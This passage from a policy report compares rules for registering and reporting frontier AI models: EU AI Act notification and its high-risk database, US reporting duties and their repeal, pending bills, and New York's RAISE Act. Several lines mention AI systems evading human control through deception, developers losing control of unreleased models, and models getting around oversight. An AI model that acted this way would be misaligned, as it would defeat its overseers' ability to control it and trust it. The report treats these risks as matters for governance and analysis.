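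The number of such cases may grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. At that time, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments. If the threshold does not change, the AI Office will have to either exempt models individually to limit the category to the leading ones or accept a longer list.

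### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also add a model to the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and extend beyond compute. The Commission has said that a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools could be decisive. Officials can therefore add a model that reached high capabilities with less than 10^25 FLOP, provided that they or the panel know about it.

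A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give new reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model that a provider should have reported but did not. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition, not from when the Commission discovered it, and the provider may face a fine.

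The provider must notify the Commission but needs no approval to train or release the model. The Commission can still intervene afterwards. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), recounts a press briefing on 11 September at which a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases officials could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

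### A list with no public entries

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no deadline for the first version.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or any count of the models providers have notified. In April, its web page on the process explained how to submit a notification but included neither. In September, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise that Cornelißen cites.

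The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. A list published today could therefore leave out some well-known models without any provider having broken the law.

Early notification may make part of the delay unavoidable. A company's plan for its next training run is among its most valuable secrets, and officials can hardly publish the name of a model that its developer has not announced, so the public list will probably always lag behind the private record. That does not explain why there is no public list of models already on sale in Europe.

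It is also hard to tell how complete the private record is. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been open with the office while larger ones hesitated to share information. The official was speaking about the rules on general-purpose models as a whole, so the remark does not show that any provider failed to notify the Commission. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), evidently because it wanted more than they had volunteered.

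### Models that never reach the EU market

Interpretations of the Act differ on whether a developer must notify the Commission of a model it never offers in the EU, and the Act's wording supports more than one answer.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act narrowly, as regulating only models on the EU market. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a separate article excludes such activities from the Act's scope. A company that places nothing on the market also falls outside the definition of a provider, so it has no duty to notify the Commission.

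A strict version of this view would exempt every model in training, since all of them are still in development and not yet on the market. Nobody would ever have to notify the Commission before release, and the words about knowing in advance would have almost no effect.

The Commission avoids this problem by considering where the developer intends to sell the model. Its *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". On this reading, a developer must report a model at the planning stage only if it intends to sell the model in Europe.

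Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says this exemption should not be read as covering models with systemic risk. Under that interpretation, the Act would apply to a frontier model even if its developer used it only in-house.

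The 2025 guidelines fall somewhere between these positions. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The readings lead to different results in only some cases:

| What the developer does with a model above 10^25 FLOP | Must it notify? |
|---|---|
| Uses the model internally for some months, then releases it in the EU as planned | Yes, from the planning stage |
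| Never releases the model, but relies on it to run a service for EU customers | Yes, under the 2025 guidelines |
| Uses the model only for its own research | No on the narrow reading; yes on the broad reading of recital 97 |
| Sells the model only outside the EU and clearly excludes use in the EU | Probably not; a company that builds it into a product for the EU becomes the provider |

The third case is the one that worries Kwon and Casper, and it is less clear-cut than it looks. A company might use an unreleased model to write the code and training data for the model it sells. One could argue that the unreleased model is essential to the product, but one could equally answer that customers never use it, and that the Act defines making a model available as supplying it to the market in the course of business.

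The narrow reading, adjusted to include models that a developer intends to release, seems stronger. It follows the articles, whereas the broad reading depends on a recital, which can help interpret a duty but cannot create one. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

The gap may be smaller than this suggests for the large companies that already sell in Europe. They train most of their biggest models intending to release them, so they should notify the Commission before the period of internal use that China's system misses entirely. But the duty then depends on what the company intends, which outsiders cannot observe. A developer that has not decided whether to release a model, or prefers not to decide yet, can argue that it need not notify the Commission.

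### The database of high-risk systems

The Act's other register is based on what people use AI for, regardless of the model's size. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and names the uses in each that count as high-risk.

Article 49 of the Commission's text requires the provider of such a system to register itself and the system before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities and EU institutions must also register before using one, but private users do not have to. If a state employment service and a private recruitment agency buy the same software for ranking job applicants, only the employment service must register its use.

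Providers must also register some systems that they judge not to be high-risk. Article 6(3) allows a provider to reach that conclusion about a product meant for a sensitive area if the product does only a narrow or procedural task there. Because providers make this judgement themselves, registration gives outsiders a chance to notice if a provider has been too lenient.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each entry contains:

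| Entry | Who submits it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider | Contact details, product name, purpose, short description of inputs and operating logic, market status, any certificate, countries where it is available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| System declared not high-risk | Provider | Contact details, product name, purpose, the exemption the provider relies on, market status |
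| Use by a public body | The public body | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection |

*Article 71* makes the Commission responsible for the database and requires most of it to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Anyone should be able to download and analyse the entries, which took a lot of work with China's old algorithm registry.

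Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries contain less detail than public entries, such as those for tools that screen job applicants. They leave out the description of the system's logic, the instructions for use and the summaries of the impact assessments.

Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, register them with national authorities, not in the EU database. Companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions register the tests, but the public can see those entries only if the company agrees.

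### Why a frontier model does not appear there

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when a company adds other parts, such as a user interface. The database records systems, so a frontier model cannot have its own entry.

A general-purpose model with a chat interface is an AI system, but the database covers only systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The chatbot's developer therefore does not normally have to register it, though they do normally have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If another company builds the same model into software that ranks job applicants, that software must be registered.

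Annex VIII requires the entry to describe the system's purpose, components and functions. A provider might name the underlying model there, but no field specifically requires it. If officials found a serious fault in a frontier model, they could not rely on the database to identify the hiring or policing tools that depended on it. China's rule that an application must display the name of its underlying model is more useful for this purpose.

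### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act known as the digital omnibus. One would have ended the registration of systems that their providers declare not high-risk. The Commission reasoned that such systems pose no significant risk, so making companies register them would be a disproportionate burden (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025). Providers would still have had to document their assessment before putting the system on the market.

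The argument assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which registration helps outsiders check. Without registration, a company that wrongly exempted its product would have left no public trace. The European Parliament and the member states' governments evidently wanted to keep the requirement, because their provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 included a duty to register, according to Digital Policy Alert.

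The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 27 July. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI-risk non-profit's copy of the full text, shows that lawmakers left Article 49 unchanged and cut two fields from the form instead. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system is not high-risk or list the countries where they sell it, but they must still name the exemption they rely on. A journalist or a rival can therefore see that a company has exempted its product, but not how it justified the decision. Article 49 still mentions one of the deleted fields because the drafters overlooked a cross-reference.

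The omnibus did not touch Articles 51 and 52, so the duty to notify the Commission of powerful models is unchanged.

The amendments' effect on when database registration begins is harder to work out. They postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but they do not mention Section 5, which contains Article 49. Future of Life Institute's *Article 49* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, in line with the Act's original timetable. On a literal reading, companies have had to register since then.

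That makes little sense in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which does not yet apply to Annex III systems. The form also requires a declaration that the system conforms to requirements that are not yet in force. Registration is more likely to begin with those rules in December 2027, but the Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed either date.

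Even then the database will fill slowly. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Is the database running?

In August 2026 the European Commission had a website called the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, which it presented as the official database under Article 71. But the pages carried the heading "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and the front page showed no entries. It is unclear whether companies can register there yet.

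According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider registers by first proving its identity, with documents that differ between member states, and then completing an online form for each system. It must also upload the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Providers that exempt their own systems must register too.

The law does not require enough registration or disclosure for the database to provide the comprehensive view of AI systems in use across the EU advertised on its front page. Most AI systems are not high-risk, private companies do not have to register their use of high-risk systems, and the public will not be able to see the police and border entries.

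## The United States government: compulsory reporting, its repeal and the bills since

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government required companies to report their plans for the largest training runs, whether or not they meant to sell the resulting model. The requirement therefore covered purely internal models, which China's filing system does not cover and the EU's notification requirement may not. President Trump revoked the requirement on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had turned it into a permanent system. The government has since relied on companies' cooperation, while members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from disclosure duties to a ban.

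### Reporting under a defence law

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to describe their planned and ongoing training, how they protected it from attackers, and who held the model's weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

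The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. No company can measure those abilities before it trains the model, so Biden also set numerical thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). Commerce proposed changing some of them in September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

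| What triggers a report | 2023 order | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a cluster: speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second |
| Having a cluster: network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

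A cluster that just meets the speed threshold could complete a reportable training run in under two weeks at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed. Officials who knew where such clusters were would therefore know who could carry out a reportable run, even if the owner had not reported one.

Biden required reporting under the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a new law from Congress. The Act gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. It lets them require reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can supply the military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already ran surveys of this kind.

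Because the reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to justify a safety measure as a study of defence suppliers. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signal-intelligence equipment were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing powerful models, how reliable those models were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that the president's authority under the Act depends on how one defines "national defense". The statutory definition includes homeland security and "any directly related activity". Commerce's argument is strong for a model that can find flaws in military software, but weaker for a rule that covers every model above a certain size.

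### The quarterly reports Commerce proposed

The September 2024 proposal would have replaced one-off requests with a routine:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS a list of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds that it has under way or plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, which it must answer within 30 days.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
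4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this every quarter, and can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The questions had to cover the four subjects in Biden's order: training activities and their security, control of the weights, red-team results, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. BIS could add others.

Officials would have had three to six months' notice of a run that a company planned well in advance. A run due to start on 14 October would have appeared in the April notice, six months ahead, while one due to start on 16 October would have first appeared in the July notice, three months ahead. If BIS sent its questions promptly and the company took 30 days to answer, BIS could have had details of the run two to five months before it began.

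The system would have worked less well for sudden decisions. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May and finish it in June would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July. The EU's two-week deadline works better here. But the EU receives little more than a compute estimate at first, whereas BIS could have asked about security and tests, then asked new questions in later quarters. Those later questions would also have eased the difficulty that led McKernon and colleagues to wait until release, because officials could have asked about a model's abilities once its training had finished.

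The duty applied to any person or organisation in the United States and to American companies' foreign branches, but not to foreign companies training abroad. It applied whether or not the model was sold, so a company that trained a model purely to automate its own research would have had to report the run.

The proposal would have created a registry of training runs and computing clusters without requiring a licence for either. Companies would have had to report the results of relevant red-team tests, but BIS did not prescribe which tests they must run. A notification would not have given BIS any power to delay or forbid a training run.

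In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information vital for ensuring that these technologies were safe, could withstand cyberattacks and would be hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. It expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of companies' time a year. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is little for a company that can afford a cluster of this size.

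### What Commerce collected before the repeal

On 26 January 2024, Commerce's BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. By September it had received initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

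The survey answers are not public. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to release confidential business information collected this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Commerce does not appear to have published how many companies answered, either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the survey revealed a training run that officials did not already know about, or whether anyone in government acted on the answers.

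BIS also chose which companies to survey, so it would have missed any it had never heard of, a gap that a registry is meant to close. The proposed rule would have required any company above the thresholds to report without being asked.

The quarterly reporting rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The government had a compulsory survey, but it never received a quarterly report under the rule.

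The repeal ended the reporting scheme before anyone could tell whether early notice helps. In September 2024, Commerce believed that all or virtually all models then in use fell below its compute threshold. A registry set up that autumn might therefore have been nearly empty, and it would have become useful only as companies began larger training runs.

Trump objected to regulation in general. In a later order he described his administration as "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. That is a weak argument against a rule that applied to at most 15 wealthy companies. Opponents could reasonably reply that Commerce planned to revise the thresholds and could ask a company any question once the company had notified it.

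### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for government testing before release. The final order allows up to 30 days for each review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

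Classified tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. Based on the results, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether the model is strong enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for the decision while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that will use it before everyone else.

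Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order allows officials up to 30 days of access to a model, but does not impose a waiting period or give them a veto over its release. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The order does not mention registration, so it neither creates a registry nor rules one out.

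Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Newsday also quoted Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who supported it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

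Warner is only partly right. The 2026 order gives officials direct access to models, which provides better evidence of their abilities than a company's survey answers, but it does not restore the reporting duty. Officials see only the models that developers choose to bring them, and they test mainly for cyber capabilities. The formal access period comes shortly before release, so a company could use a model internally for months before that period begins.

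### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is unpublished but not classified, unlike the tests and the threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the public still had not seen it, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

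There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on tests they had seen, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because other developers need to know how to submit a model, how their secrets will be protected and what officials may do with the results.

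The secrecy also favours the companies that saw the draft. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Their exclusion affects coverage as well as fairness, because a voluntary scheme can only include companies that know how to join.

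### The accord and the task force

Officials considered a stronger arrangement in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described plans for an independent regulator, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), that would vet models with input from the industry. Finra is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight.

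In September, the administration instead settled on a pact with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan for self-regulation, based on independent audits and internal controls.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now oversees this work. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). 杨, in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* ("US AI chief says recommendations on responsible AI development will come soon"), reports that it has a 120-day term and three committees, which deal with reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and accountability. Clayton would not promise a date for its recommendations. If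 the 120 days began with the first meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An incident report can alert officials to a model they did not know about, but only after something has gone wrong.

On 3 December, the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. They agreed on dates, which The Next Web's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) sets out:

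| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

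The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

None of these five commitments requires a company to tell the government which models it has or which ones it is about to train. An external auditor may well learn this, but the auditor works for the company. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale still advises companies to take such promises seriously and to check that any voluntary commitment matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

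### The bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The proposals below are the most relevant to registration, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Registry, licence or ban? | Status |
|---|---|---|
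| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | Licence that includes registration | An outline, never a bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | In effect a licence, with earlier reporting | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Compulsory testing, closest to a registry | Introduced in the Senate |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Introduced in the Senate |
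| House draft, June 2026 | Disclosure duty | Draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Power to block models | Draft |
| Senate disclosure measure, September 2026 | Disclosure duty | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Ban | Introduced |

The earliest proposal, and one of the strictest, came in September 2023, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page outline for a new independent oversight body. It would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, developers would have to register information about their models, test them before deployment and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate four months earlier. Supporters could take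 this as a sign that the industry would accept licensing, but critics suspected that large companies liked the idea because smaller rivals would struggle to get a licence.

A bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which covered only extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Under the group's April 2024 outline, developers would notify officials before a large training run and obtain a licence before deployment. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models. Its narrow scope addressed the complaint that licensing would burden ordinary software, but not the objection that officials would have to judge models using still-immature tests. Romney introduced the bill two weeks before the congressional term ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing.

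Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

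The 2025 bill does not require the department to approve each model, so it is closer to Hadfield and colleagues' registry than to the senators' own licence of 2023. Its main advantage over a registry is that officials could examine the model itself instead of having to trust the developer's description. This access is also its main risk, because a government programme that held the weights of several leading models would be a very attractive target for spies. Licensing could still follow, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

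The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters think such systems are too dangerous for any company to build, in which case a registry would record the danger without preventing it. The magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

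Lawmakers looking for a compromise have mostly chosen disclosure. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states from regulating model development for three years. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies. Neither duty would create a registry unless companies also had to submit entries to an official record. A published risk report might cover only the models that a company wants to discuss.

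The Senate negotiators' draft goes further. It would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The blocking power would differ from a licence if developers could release models without asking first. But it would need some form of advance notice to work well, because officials can hardly block a model in time if they don't know it exists.

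Others would rely more on the courts. In October, a House Democrat put forward a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The threat of lawsuits may make developers more careful, but someone has to be harmed before a lawsuit reveals what the company knew.

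### Disclosing AI's part in building AI

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants binding rules in place of voluntary promises. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI and other organisations argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for government standards, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally.

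ARI followed this in October by proposing that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, presents the proposal as a way to let the federal government see this work more closely while Clayton's task force decides how the government should deal with developers. It would not require a licence or ban the work, and no one appears to have introduced it as a bill.

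The proposal would fill a gap in most registries, because a model's size and training compute do not show whether people or an earlier model designed its training, wrote its code and chose its data. If AI is doing more of that work each year, the next model may arrive sooner than officials would expect from a company's staff size or past record. Officials would need the same information to enforce Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

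Developers have grounds to resist reporting how they use AI in research, because this is a valuable secret and the line between an ordinary coding assistant and a system that does research is hard to draw. If officials asked only whether a company used AI, every developer would give the same answer. Officials would learn more from measurable facts, such as how many experiments AI agents ran without a person's approval, or how much computing power they used.

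The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. After the Democrats' large gains in November's elections, WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new term.

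## New York and other US states: registering the developer instead of the model

From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest developers of frontier models to register with a new state office. The register covers companies, and the law does not require their entries to name any models. Officials will learn about individual models mainly from separate filings on safety and risk. California already requires very similar filings but keeps no register.

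State rules matter more than usual here, because Congress has not replaced the federal reporting duty that Trump revoked.

### How New York came to register developers

The current state laws grew partly out of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that the next round of state bills dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions and focused on transparency, partly because of the fight over that bill.

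New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it would put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had agreed with her to amend it. The law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the agreement included a new office to receive developers' reports.

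Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some provisions a "marked departure" from the California law, and registration is an obvious example.

### What a developer has to enter

Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, contains the registration duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier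 developers do not have to register.

The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- the names and details of three contacts, the first of whom must answer officials' questions about the law

The rule on owners is much stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must list only those who own at least half. Federal securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies, which may explain the difference.

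New York's list covers only one of the twelve subjects in McKernon and colleagues' design, company details, and adds ownership. The EU's compute-based notification has nearly the opposite contents. New York's entry would show officials whom to call in an emergency and help them find out who might have influence over a developer, but it would not help them judge what the developer was building.

### Renewal, payment and the public list

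A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The section gives no deadline for reporting a change, whereas Chinese companies have 10 working days. The wording about transfers is odd because none of the listed fields identifies a model, so officials could not use the statement to track a model's ownership.

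Releasing a new model does not trigger a renewal. A company that registers in December 2026 and keeps the same names, owners, addresses and contacts could train and release several generations of models before its next statement in December 2028.

Large frontier developers pay the full cost of administering the law. The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, divides that cost among them in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on something like revenue. Either way, each additional company that registers should reduce what the others pay, so registered developers have a small financial reason to point out a rival that has not registered.

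The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out the three contacts. The section excludes nothing else, so the office may also be free to publish owners and addresses.

Section 1428 forbids a company to operate without a statement, and a company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The section does not create a licence, because the office cannot refuse a complete statement or remove a developer from the register. New York therefore lacks the "off-switch" that Hadfield saw in the power to suspend a registration.

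### Could the office ask about models?

The listed fields do not include a model, a training run or a compute figure. A developer must know whether it has passed 10^26 operations to work out whether it has to register, but it does not have to tell the office which model passed that threshold or by how much.

The office could probably require a short list of models and their training compute without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Section 1429 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer could object that the specific list in the law limits the statement to corporate details, but that objection looks weak against two such broad provisions, and a list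 of models would plainly serve the law's purpose.

The online registration portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office does not appear to have published its registration form, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires more information than the statute lists.

It is also not publicly known who has registered. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register, but does not report that either has. There was no public list in early December, but the duty to publish one does not take effect until 1 January, with the rest of the law.

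### The filings that do concern models

The RAISE Act requires four other kinds of document, which will give the state most of its information about models. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Reporting* (2026) describe their contents.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The developer's website |
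| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The developer's website |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | The office, in confidence |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident | The office |

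The transparency report is the closest thing New York has to a registry entry for a model, because each new release needs one. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They do not have to state the training compute, the number of parameters or the training data.

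Developers publish these reports on their own websites and do not have to send them to the office, so an official who wanted a list of released models would have to compile it from those sites. The reports may also add little to what companies already publish, since a developer can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that leading companies often release with a new model.

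The Act requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a model internally and have outsiders test it for months before publishing anything about it.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summaries partly fill that gap. If a company began using a new model internally in February and released it in September, at least two summaries would be due before the transparency report. State officials could then learn of a serious risk well before the public, which China's filing system does not allow for.

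How much the summaries will contain depends heavily on the developer. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify how often a company must assess a model or how detailed the summary must be. The company's safety framework must describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the company must follow that framework. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can choose infrequent assessments or a high bar for starting one.

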